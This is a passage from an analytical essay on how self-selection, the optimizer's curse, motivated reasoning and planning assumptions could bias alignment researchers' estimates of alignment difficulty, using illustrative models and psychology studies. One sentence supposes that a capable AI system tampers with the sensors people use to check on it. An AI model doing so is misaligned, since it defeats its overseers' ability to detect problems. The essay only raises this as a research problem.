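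### An illustrative model of entry

A simple model shows how much this sorting could distort the field's average. None of its numbers comes from data.

We can measure difficulty in orders of magnitude relative to the available effort x, so that 0 means D equals x and 2 means D is a hundred times x. The true difficulty on this scale is d. Every potential recruit makes an honest estimate, m, which follows a normal distribution centred on d with a standard deviation of 2, so hundredfold errors are common. People join if m is between −1 and 1, meaning they think alignment needs between a tenth of the available effort and ten times as much.

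Let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and let a = (−1 − d)/2 and b = (1 − d)/2. Then

share who join = Φ(b) − Φ(a)

average estimate of those who join = d + 2 · [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)]

If d = 2, alignment needs a hundred times the available effort. Then a = −1.5 and b = −0.5, so the share who join is 0.3085 − 0.0668 = 0.2417, or about 24 percent. Their average estimate is 2 + 2 × (0.1295 − 0.3521)/0.2417, which is about 0.16. The average insider therefore thinks alignment needs about 1.4 times the available effort, which is too low by a factor of about 70.

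| True difficulty | Share who join | Insiders' average estimate | Stay out because it looks too easy | Stay out because it looks hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of x | 24% | 0.7 times x | 69% | 7% |
| Equal to x | 38% | equal to x | 31% | 31% |
| 100 times x | 24% | 1.4 times x | 7% | 69% |
| 10,000 times x | 6% | 2 times x | 1% | 93% |

If the true difficulty rises ten-thousandfold, from a hundredth of x to 100 times x, the insiders' average estimate only about doubles. If the true difficulty is 100 times x, someone who took that average at face value would conclude that about 40 percent more work could solve the problem.

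In practice, the insiders' average is almost no help in working out which world is real, because nobody knows the rule for joining well enough to correct for the selection. With several hundred insiders, an average of 0.16 would be easy to distinguish from one of −0.16, and a statistician who knew the exact rule could work back to d. But if everyone overestimated the available effort by about 50 percent, the average would be close to 0.16 even if D were exactly equal to x.

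If D is 100 times x, people outside the field who found the problem hopeless outnumber those who found it too easy by about ten to one, and if D is a hundredth of x, the ratio reverses. People's reasons for leaving or never joining could therefore be better evidence about D than the insiders' average estimate, if someone collected them from a fair sample.

Better evidence would shrink the field more than it would correct the field's average estimate. With D at 100 times x, halving the standard deviation to 1 cuts the share who join to 16 percent and raises their average estimate only to 0.49. Halving it again cuts the share to 2 percent and raises the average to 0.81. So if evidence about D improves greatly and the field keeps growing from the same pool of recruits, either the problem is of intermediate difficulty or people are joining for reasons other than their estimates.

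### Joining for other reasons

Many people probably join for other reasons, such as enjoying the mathematics, having friends in the field, or being paid well. If those reasons are unrelated to difficulty, their estimates scatter around the truth and move the insiders' average back toward it. Suppose again that D is 100 times x. If a quarter of insiders joined regardless of their estimates, the average rises from 0.16 to 0.62. If half did, it rises to 1.08, and the error falls from a factor of 70 to about 8.

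People also leave for reasons unrelated to how hard they think alignment is. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The author calls funding the main requirement for such work and urges others to stay in the field. Such departures do not push the average estimate in any particular direction.

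The range of estimates that keeps people in the field may also be wider than the model assumes, because the stakes are high. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. On those figures, the most that further alignment work could lower the risk fell from 50 percentage points to 8. But a 5 percent chance of extinction might still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, according to Transformer, and a person could devote a career to reducing it. If people in the model join when their estimate is within three orders of magnitude of x instead of one, 69 percent join and their average rises to 1.02.

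### The optimizer's curse

The entry model assumes that people ask only whether the difficulty is in the right range. Many also compare alignment with other careers and choose the one that looks most valuable, which introduces another error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is often one that was too high.

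In their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation results in 2007.

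Suppose a graduate compares alignment with pandemic prevention and global poverty, and chooses the one where she thinks a year of her work would do the most good. If she takes her estimates at face value and alignment comes out highest, she has probably overestimated its value. For given stakes, that value is proportional to f(x), so she may have put too much probability on difficulties close to the available effort. She would then have the suspected bias without any wish to believe that alignment is that hard. But she could equally have overestimated her own ability or the size of the stakes, and the curse does not show which.

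The optimizer's curse also favours uncertain options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. True effectiveness varied equally in both groups, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative charities were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that a similar problem affects comparisons between AI safety research and giving cash to poor people, since the value of the research is much more uncertain.

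Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate toward what one would have expected before the analysis, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. In titotal's simulation, a well-studied charity keeps four-fifths of its estimated value after this correction, and a speculative one keeps a fifth. titotal chose the size of the errors in the simulation and so knew how much to correct. Nobody has compared an estimate of D with the true value, so we don't know how much an alignment researcher should discount her own estimate.

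Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived a related result for rational agents with different prior beliefs. An agent who tries to choose the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she overestimated than one she underestimated. The same mechanism leads agents to overestimate their control over the outcome. For an alignment researcher, that would mean overestimating how much depends on her work. The result is theoretical and concerns idealised agents, so applying it to alignment researchers is only an analogy.

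### When the most optimistic group acts first

Random errors do more harm when one group can take a risk that affects everyone. In the forum discussion of Anthropic's three scenarios, a commenter supposed that people start with reasonable beliefs about alignment difficulty plus some noise. Those whose errors happened to be optimistic would see more to gain from success in medium-difficulty worlds, so they would be more willing to speed up AI development to achieve it. The commenter called this a unilateralism problem, meaning that only one group has to be willing to take the risky step.

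In the entry model, if ten groups make independent estimates with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the lowest will on average be about three orders of magnitude below the truth. That group could proceed in good faith, and by bringing the deadline closer it would reduce x for everybody. The commenter still thought people should mostly act on their own understanding of the problem, but found it worrying that another major organisation was trying to build the most capable systems.

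### Arguments go through selection too

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) extends the point from people to arguments. Sempere writes that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, and that no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against them. He quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, that compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time critics of apologetics, so even a fair-minded visitor will find that the apologists have a reply to every common objection. Similarly, people who think the case for AI risk is nonsense rarely spend years refuting it, though their arguments might become much more competitive if someone forced them to.

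According to the same discussion, this does not make the case wrong, since defenders of evolution had similar collections of replies to creationists. But it does make "I looked at the arguments and one side clearly won" much weaker evidence. A better test is whether people tend to move toward the view as they become better informed.

Sempere objected to very high estimates of the probability of catastrophe, such as 80 percent by 2070, and put it at about 10 percent himself. His point does not straightforwardly favour intermediate estimates when applied to difficulty. Someone who concludes that alignment is easy may write up the reasons once and turn to other problems, as Garriga-Alonso proposed to do, while someone who concludes that it is out of reach may keep writing for years to persuade governments to stop AI development. Newcomers would then find a better-developed case for "very hard"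 than for "easy", which would push their estimates of difficulty up.

Shared arguments also undermine the model's assumption that people's errors are independent. If everyone has read the same essays, their estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, and asking more people will not correct the error.

### What insiders and outsiders can conclude

Selection does not make any member's belief irrational. A researcher who estimated D carefully, allowed for the noise in her estimate and then joined has the same evidence as before. She would be wrong, though, to become more confident because nearly all her colleagues roughly agreed with her, since in the model they would do so whatever the true difficulty was. Economists call this mistake selection neglect, and *Everyday econometricians* links it to overoptimism in people who learn from others.

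Asking outsiders does not avoid the problem, because they have been selected too. In a forum debate about why general forecasters rate AI risk lower than specialists do, one participant granted that perhaps only people who already took the risk seriously became safety researchers, but added that forecasters who took it seriously might already have left forecasting to work on it.

In the model, if D is 100 times x, the people who stay out overestimate D by a factor of about 4 on average, while the insiders are off by a factor of 70. If D equals x, the insiders are right on average, and the 62 percent who stay out are all wrong by more than a factor of ten. Half of them think the problem is too easy to need them, and half think it is hopeless.

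## How motives could pull estimates toward the middle

Alignment researchers have reasons to want the problem to be hard but solvable, and that wish could affect how they handle evidence about it. This effect would act on people already in the field, unlike self-selection, which determines who ends up there and works even if nobody changes their mind. Nobody has measured the effect of motives in alignment researchers. The case for it rests on psychologists' and economists' findings about other people, plus a few insiders' descriptions of how people in the field behave.

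### How a wish becomes a belief

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda's (1990) review of experiments. She distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular answer. The second group try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

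The wish first affects what comes to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and then build a theory about why people with her personality succeed. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories, so her conclusion seems objective to her.

The wish also affects how strictly people test evidence. In one of Kunda's own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only if the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. The comparison with men matters because people can also reasonably doubt unwelcome evidence if it contradicts something they already had grounds to believe. Men presumably had the same earlier beliefs about caffeine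 as women, but the article didn't threaten them.

This has limits. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Right after reading a single study, everyone moved toward its conclusion, including people who disliked it. People criticized the study they disliked only after the experimenters had supplied criticisms to use. Kunda concludes that people believe unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it.

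An alignment researcher can nearly always find an objection to evidence that her work is unnecessary or hopeless. If a new training method works well on current models, suggesting that her work is unnecessary, she can answer that these models are not yet more capable than people and that the method may fail once they are. If a theorist argues that no method of her kind could ever work on a superintelligent system, she can answer that the argument relies on an idealised system and that developers will correct their mistakes as they go. Both answers are reasonable. She would be biased if she looked hard for objections in these two cases but accepted, without much checking, a result suggesting that somewhat more work of her kind would help.

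Being conscientious may not protect a researcher from bias. Kunda suspected that people who want both the right answer and a particular answer might be more biased, because thinking harder helps them find better justifications for the answer they want. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this.

### Why the middle might be attractive

An alignment researcher has a motive to reject both the view that alignment is easy and the view that it is hopeless. If it turns out to be easy, she has spent years on a problem that AI companies would have solved without her, and her funding and her standing among colleagues become harder to defend. If it turns out to be hopeless, she loses her reason to work on it.

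Kunda's review includes an experiment with a similar structure. The experimenters made some people feel extremely unusual and others extremely ordinary. People dislike both feelings, and each group became quicker to accept descriptions of themselves as the opposite. This is a push away from both extremes, but the experiment measured how fast people agreed with adjectives about themselves, which is very different from estimating a probability about AI.

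Two other experiments come closer to the suspected bias. People who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it. They seem to have wanted their preparation to be useful. In one of the experiments, however, effort changed only people's ratings, on a six-point scale, of how likely they themselves were to have to take the test. It did not change the percentage chance they gave for others in the same situation. The motive may have changed how likely a given percentage felt, rather than the percentage people estimated.

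Economists have described the same tendency as a trade-off. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model a person who enjoys looking forward to a good future but makes worse decisions if her hopes are too high. Some optimism is worth having because the pleasure grows in direct proportion to the hope, while a little excess hope does her little harm, since a decision close to the best one is nearly as good. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, also consider motivation, since a person who believes her effort will pay off is more likely to persist.

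A simple model, with invented numbers, applies this to alignment. A researcher considers three possibilities: the work that will happen anyway is enough, extra work decides the outcome, or alignment is out of reach. For each possibility, q is the probability that the evidence supports, p is the probability she believes, and a is how appealing the possibility is to her. She gains a · p from each belief and loses c · (p − q)² for its inaccuracy. Since the three probabilities must still add up to 100 percent, the beliefs that suit her best are

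p = q + (a − ā) / 2c

where ā is the average appeal of the three possibilities. Probability moves toward whatever is more appealing than average, and it moves further if being wrong costs her little. The table takes 1/2c to be 0.3 and gives "out of reach" no appeal at all.

| What appeals to her | Enough work already | Extra work decides | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (what the evidence supports) | 40% | 10% | 50% |
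| Being needed | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Being needed and being safe, equally | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Being needed, and being safe twice as much | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The second row describes the researcher with the suspected bias in the earlier comparison of errors. But researchers also want themselves and their families to live, which gives them a motive to believe that alignment is easy. If being safe appeals to a researcher twice as much as being needed, the intermediate zone gains no probability and she is an ordinary optimist. If safety appeals to her even more, she puts too little probability on the zone.

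Motives therefore produce the suspected bias only if researchers' wish to be needed is fairly strong compared with their wish to be safe. That could be true of people whose colleagues and funders ask every week whether their work matters, while the catastrophe seems remote. Nobody has data on whether it is true.

A researcher's loss from being wrong, c, is easier to judge. If she overestimates the chance that her work will be decisive, she may waste part of her career, but she is unlikely to discover the error before the outcome is known, and the error hardly changes that outcome. In the model, a small c allows a large distortion.

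### Plenty of material and no clear answer

Also, motives can sway a judgment only where the evidence is open to interpretation. Kunda describes research by Dunning and colleagues in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones. This tendency shrank when the researchers gave people a specific definition of the trait.

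People also need enough information before their motives can bias their judgment. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to meet or date someone rated that person as more likeable after learning a good deal about them. In another, the prospect of a date with a White woman did not improve White men's ratings of her when they knew little about her beyond her favourite foods and colours. Kunda's explanation is that they had nothing with which to justify a higher rating. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found the same pattern in simulated wage disputes, where giving negotiators more background information made their judgments of a fair wage more self-serving.

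Both conditions that favour bias are present in alignment. Researchers have many experiments, incidents and essays to draw on, and no accepted way to turn them into a value of D. If motives affect researchers, the effect should be largest on estimates of how hard the whole problem is and smallest on narrow questions that someone can check, such as whether a method detects a hidden goal that another team has planted in a model.

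### Debaters who argue for a side they did not choose

The best evidence that advocacy itself changes beliefs comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). The researchers studied four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against each motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their side. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, just before and just after the debates.

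One debate was on a motion to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. In a survey, the debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's open-border zone. If more than 35 percent did, that would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, so they had a reason to say what they really thought.

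Before the tournament, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points, in favor of their own sides. They also differed by 5.9 points on how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Both gaps remained after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments. When the researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the two online tournaments, the next day, most of the gap on those questions remained.

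These effects are about 21 percent as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They varied a lot by topic. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. Debaters with more years of experience had less than half the gap of the others on factual questions, but they were no less biased in estimating their side's chances of winning.

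Schwardmann and colleagues also tested the economists' prediction that people distort their beliefs less when errors cost more. At the online tournaments, they offered €5 for some answers and €50 for others, and their prize rule penalised the square of the error, as in the model above. If people had only the prize to lose by being wrong, the larger prize should have cut the gap to a tenth of its size. On factual questions, the gap was 7.5 points at €5 and 8.1 points at €50. The gap in debaters' confidence in their side fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

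That is evidence against the idea that people trade off comfort and accuracy even roughly as the model describes. The researchers found another explanation for part of the effect. Debaters came up with more arguments for their own side, as their job required, and then apparently failed to allow for this. This could happen to someone who doesn't care which answer is true. An interpretability researcher who has spent years working out how interpretability could prevent a catastrophe will know more arguments for that conclusion than against it.

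Grant applicants, like debaters, have to argue for a set position, in their case that the problem is of intermediate difficulty. They must argue that it will not be solved without the money and that the money would help solve it. If debaters shift their beliefs after preparing for 15 minutes to argue a randomly chosen side, people who write such proposals every year may well do so too.

The size of the shift is harder to apply to researchers. A gap of 7.2 points between opposing sides means that each side moved about 3.6 points from a neutral position. If the evidence supports a 10 percent probability for the intermediate zone, a shift of that size would raise it to nearly 14 percent, and the researcher would overestimate the value of extra work by more than a third. But debaters argue about public policy for an hour and then switch topics. Years of advocacy could have a much larger effect,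 or a smaller one if researchers hear good objections from colleagues and have time to think about them.

### Assigned roles in bargaining

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on negotiators, run by the two authors and their colleagues, that support the same conclusion. In the best known of these, an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Two students take the two roles, read the same 27 pages of case materials and try to settle. If they fail, each pays legal fees and the motorcyclist receives whatever a real judge decided. Before negotiating, each student guesses the judge's award and earns a bonus if the guess is close.

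Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran this experiment with 98 business students. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award nearly $22,000 higher than students playing the driver did, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. When other pairs first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case, the difference was under $5,000 and 4 percent failed to settle.

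Warning people about the bias, by contrast, had no effect in the group's earlier work. Negotiators who heard about it expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. An alignment researcher who reads about the suspected bias and concludes that it explains other people's agendas may be making the same mistake.

An earlier version of the experiment varied only when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Students who knew their role first did settle less often.

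Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first. But the effect was much smaller, and their statistical analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success because the results went in the same direction and self-serving judgments of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. The bias is probably real, but the original study probably exaggerated its size.

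If timing matters for researchers too, those who estimated the difficulty of alignment before they had an agenda should be less biased than those who learned most of what they know on the job. But many people's first estimate is probably rough, and they keep revising it for years after they have taken a side.

Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their side, but that lawyers choose which side to work for, so they may have leaned that way before they took the job. Alignment researchers also chose their side, so the studies that assigned sides at random are more informative, even though their participants were debaters and students.

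### Therapists who test their own therapies

Research on psychotherapy provides evidence about working scientists. Many people who run trials of a therapy also favour it, and reviewers have often checked whether this preference, known as researcher allegiance, goes along with better results for that therapy. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) combined 30 such reviews and found an average correlation of 0.26, which they call a moderate effect. Statistically, the researchers' preferences account for about 7 percent of the variation in results.

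The correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its measured success does not show which came first. Researchers may favour the therapies that really do work better, a rival explanation that Munder, Flückiger and colleagues set out in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* Similarly, an interpretability researcher who finds that interpretability works may have favoured it because it does.

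The 2013 review also found that the correlation depended on whether the reviewers believed in allegiance bias. People who look for motivated reasoning in others can have an allegiance too, including anyone who sets out to show that alignment researchers are biased.

This evidence applies best to claims about whether a particular agenda is working. A therapist who prefers a therapy has a reason to conclude that it succeeds, and a researcher who prefers a method similarly has a reason to underestimate how much work it still needs. Her preference would not explain why she would resist the conclusion that alignment is easy, so the therapy studies are evidence only for a bias against concluding that it is hopeless.

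### Flinching from the hard part

The most detailed account of motives within alignment research, Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, covers the same half. Wentworth argues that, apart from selection effects, individual newcomers turn away from hard problems. He imagines a researcher called Carol who wants to get an AI system to report what it really knows. She notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so nobody would see that anything had gone wrong. She briefly wonders whether the problem can be solved without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier.

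On this account, Carol flinches first and finds her reasons afterwards, so if someone argues her out of one reason, she will find another. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, call the easier version useful progress, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

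Carol's flinch becomes the suspected bias if she starts to believe that the easier problem is most of what needs solving. Her estimate of D then falls from far beyond the available effort to near it. Turning to an easier problem isn't enough to show this bias, since she could do that and still believe that alignment is far out of reach.

Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts, and that they would call his account unfair. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Without that assumption, Carol's behaviour looks sensible, because scientists often simplify a problem they cannot solve and then add the difficulties back one at a time. Each of her reasons might also be correct, and if every reason is treated as a rationalisation, she has no way to show that she isn't flinching.

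His own view is also convenient. He believes that the core problems defeat most current researchers, but that people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist can find ways to make progress on them. If that is right, the problem is of intermediate difficulty for the kind of people and work he favours. He says this matches his experience, and it may, but Carol could say the same about her easier problems.

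The essay also describes a company's motive. The head of an imaginary AI laboratory wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views could, with some effort, justify racing. The company adopts the second view, or a version even more favourable to racing. Wentworth allows that the executive may be sincerely worried and merely bad at noticing his own rationalisations. Such a company needs to believe that the problem is hard enough to justify a safety team and easy enough for that team to keep up.

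### What funders and peers reward

Funders can judge whether a project has produced something much more easily than whether it has made human survival more likely. This affects who stays in the field, as Wentworth describes, but it also gives researchers a motive to believe that the work they can show funders is the work that matters.

Others have made the same complaint about funders, but the incentive can also work in the opposite direction. Work on a narrow technical problem can visibly fail, whereas a grand plan for all of alignment may never face a clear test. A researcher who fears embarrassment therefore has a reason to prefer ambitious, vague work and to believe that the problem requires it.

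A MIRI employee has described a social reward for views in the middle. He suggested that by about 2023 the leaders and largest donors of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were seriously worried about AI, which gave others in the movement financial and social reasons to sound similarly worried. In his view, the safest position to take was that AI was a large risk, but not as large as MIRI thought. He guessed that the pressure in mainstream machine learning was toward lower estimates, and that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could sound crazy there.

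This is an insider's impression, and it reflects well on MIRI, whose views were too extreme to earn the reward for sounding moderate. It also concerns the probability of catastrophe, which is separate from the value of extra work. Pressure to sound moderate would lead people to give moderate estimates of risk, but it would cause the suspected bias only if they also assumed they could do something about a moderate risk.

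### Would money push researchers this way?

MIRI's early history is a counterexample to the bluntest version of the accusation, that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. MIRI began with the aim of bringing about advanced AI as fast as possible, and its founder, Yudkowsky, assumed the result would be good. He changed his mind within a few years. According to the same employee, MIRI's first large donor, Peter Thiel, supported it because he took its staff for technological optimists, and stopped after concluding they had become too gloomy. The employee also doubts that MIRI has more money today than it would if it had stayed optimistic.

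If this account is accurate, MIRI's change of view lost it a donor and went against the mood of its supporters. That is good evidence that money did not cause the change. It is weaker evidence against other motives, because the new view gave MIRI's staff a more important job. MIRI had thought that advanced AI would be safe by default, and came to think that somebody had to make it safe, when few others were trying.

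Another reply is that anyone who wanted to be rich would not choose AI safety. People who can do alignment research can usually do other well-paid technical work, so they don't need the risk to be high to earn a living. This is a strong argument against a financial motive for researchers with sought-after technical skills, but a weaker one for people who have built careers in AI policy or campaigning, or whose reputations rest on a theory that few people outside the field value. A well-paid job elsewhere also does not replace the friends, standing or sense of purpose that a researcher would lose by deciding that her work was unnecessary.

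Critics of these accusations also point out that it is too easy to explain beliefs by incentives. AI developers profit if people think the risk is low, so incentives could explain their optimism as well as the researchers' alarm. Experts on climate change and nuclear war also have jobs that depend on a danger, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real. The claim about alignment researchers therefore has to predict something that an honest researcher would not do anyway. One such prediction is that a researcher who moves from interpretability to campaigning for a pause for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a partner's new job in another city, will gradually come to think that alignment is too hard for interpretability to solve in time.

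## Working on an assumption without believing it

A researcher can also overestimate the chance that alignment is of intermediate difficulty without wanting it to be true, if she starts to treat a planning assumption as a belief. She can plan for that case because her work would matter there, but she needs evidence to claim that alignment is probably of intermediate difficulty.

Working on an assumption can be sensible even if the assumption is false. After a disaster, a doctor first treats the patients who will survive only with treatment. She does this even if they are one in twenty of the injured, but she would be wrong to conclude from her day's work that most injured people are like them.

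### Decision weights

For each level of difficulty i, let pᵢ be the researcher's credence in it and vᵢ the amount by which her work would raise the chance of success if that level is the true one. The expected benefit of her work is the sum of pᵢ · vᵢ over all the levels. The share that comes from level i is

wᵢ = pᵢ · vᵢ / Σ pⱼ · vⱼ

which we can call the decision weight of that level. The table uses invented numbers for a fairly pessimistic researcher. Her work has small effects outside the intermediate level because partial progress may be worth something.

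| Difficulty | Credence | Gain from her work | Credence × gain | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 15% | 0.1 points | 0.015 | 1% |
| Fairly easy | 15% | 1 point | 0.15 | 12% |
| Intermediate | 10% | 8 points | 0.80 | 64% |
| Hard | 25% | 1 point | 0.25 | 20% |
| Nearly hopeless | 35% | 0.1 points | 0.035 | 3% |

The last column depends on what the researcher can do as well as on what she believes, although it looks like a credence distribution because its entries are positive and add up to 100 percent. Suppose a theorist has the same credences, but his work would add 8 points if alignment is hard, 1 point at the levels on either side, and nothing elsewhere. His decision weight for "hard" is 82 percent. If the two compared weights, they would seem to disagree sharply about alignment, although they agree on every probability.

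Treating weights as credences also counts the usefulness of the work twice. If the researcher took the last column as her beliefs and worked out new weights from it, the intermediate level would get a weight of 94 percent, though she had learned nothing about alignment.

In the strict threshold model, extra work changes the outcome only in the intermediate zone, so that zone gets all the weight whether its probability is 50 percent or 1 percent. If she is going to do this work at all, she should plan for that zone at any probability above zero. Whether she should do this work rather than something else still depends on the probability. In the table's less strict case, the probability also affects which level she should plan for. If she moved 8 of her 10 percentage points from "intermediate" to "nearly hopeless", the intermediate weight would fall to 26 percent and "hard" would lead with 40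 percent.

Psychologists have proposed that people's minds do something similar. Lieder (2016) considers someone who has time to imagine only a few possible outcomes before choosing between two actions. The best strategy is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability times how much the choice would matter if it happened, and then to correct for having imagined the important outcomes too often. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2014) reports an experiment in which people overestimated the frequency of more extreme events by a larger factor. The experiment didn't test how researchers think about their careers, but a researcher who spends her days imagining worlds where her work counts might make a similar error if she judges how likely those worlds are by how easily they come to mind.

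### How the "if" gets lost

Merely working within an assumption can make people believe it more. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an experiment by Carroll in which some people imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Ford winning then judged his victory more likely than the others did.

Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they frame the problem, what information they look for and how they judge it, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. If he is right, any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true will raise confidence in it. Planning research for a world of intermediate difficulty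 is such a task, and it goes on for years. Unlike Schwardmann's debaters, the people in these experiments did not have to argue for a side, so the effect does not seem to need a motive or an audience. However, the evidence comes from short tasks, and nobody has tested whether the effect grows or fades over a career.

The condition can also disappear as people pass a plan on. Suppose the head of a team says, "Let's assume intermediate difficulty, since we can't help otherwise." The team's written plan lists intermediate difficulty under "assumptions", with no probability. A new employee reads it and tells friends that the team thinks alignment is of intermediate difficulty. Nobody has lied, but the friends now think the team's experts believe something they may not. If the claim gets back to the head of the team, she may take it as independent support for her assumption. A hurried reader could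 make the same mistake with Anthropic's three scenarios, which came without probabilities.

Nobody has measured how often this happens in alignment. The closest evidence comes from agriculture. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the claims that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw through more than 3,600 documents. In 9 percent of the citation paths, authors had turned a hedged claim, such as "up to 40 percent", into a flat one without new data. In about 8 percent, they had done the reverse. Because these rates are so close, the study gives little reason to expect a steady drift toward certainty, although an author who adds "roughly" to a claim does not restore a condition that someone else dropped.

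### Yudkowsky's warning

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was a joke, but most of the argument was serious. He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, and he warned people against coping with that by acting as if their own clever scheme will work, on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it won't.

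He had made the same point in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company whose drones carry money. Coral, a security expert, tells Amber that the drones will almost certainly be insecure. Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral says is false, because she can only win if Coral is wrong, and admits that she says this whenever winning looks unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing that once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

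The arithmetic supports Coral. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being true, and has a 50 percent chance of working when all three are true, it has only a 1.35 percent chance of working overall. A plan that needs none of the assumptions and has a 2 percent chance of working would be better, though it would sound much less hopeful. The assumptions may also depend on each other. If the second has a 60 percent chance given the first, and the third an 80 percent chance given both, the chance that all three are true rises to 14.4 percent. But someone who adds an assumption each time she meets bad news probably isn't keeping track of these probabilities.

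Yudkowsky had two further objections. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something unforeseen went well and people who had kept a realistic view were ready to use it. He also expected desperate schemes to do harm and take resources from better work. Both objections are judgments rather than findings, and the first is hard to test.

He proposed that people change their goal instead of their beliefs, and aim to raise the log-odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, he thought this less harmful than adopting a false belief, because people infer other beliefs from a false one and then make bad predictions and silly decisions.

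Measured in log-odds, doubling a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival counts for about as much as raising a 10 percent chance to 18 percent. A researcher who adopts this measure can therefore value her work without believing that alignment is of intermediate difficulty, which removes one motive for the suspected bias. But the increase from 10 to 18 percent adds about 800 times as much to the chance of survival, so the measure is a poor guide to where she should work. One reader pointed out that it can also rank the worse of two gambles higher. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent, it averages 0.55 percent, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent, but the average log-odds are lower.

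### Playing to your outs

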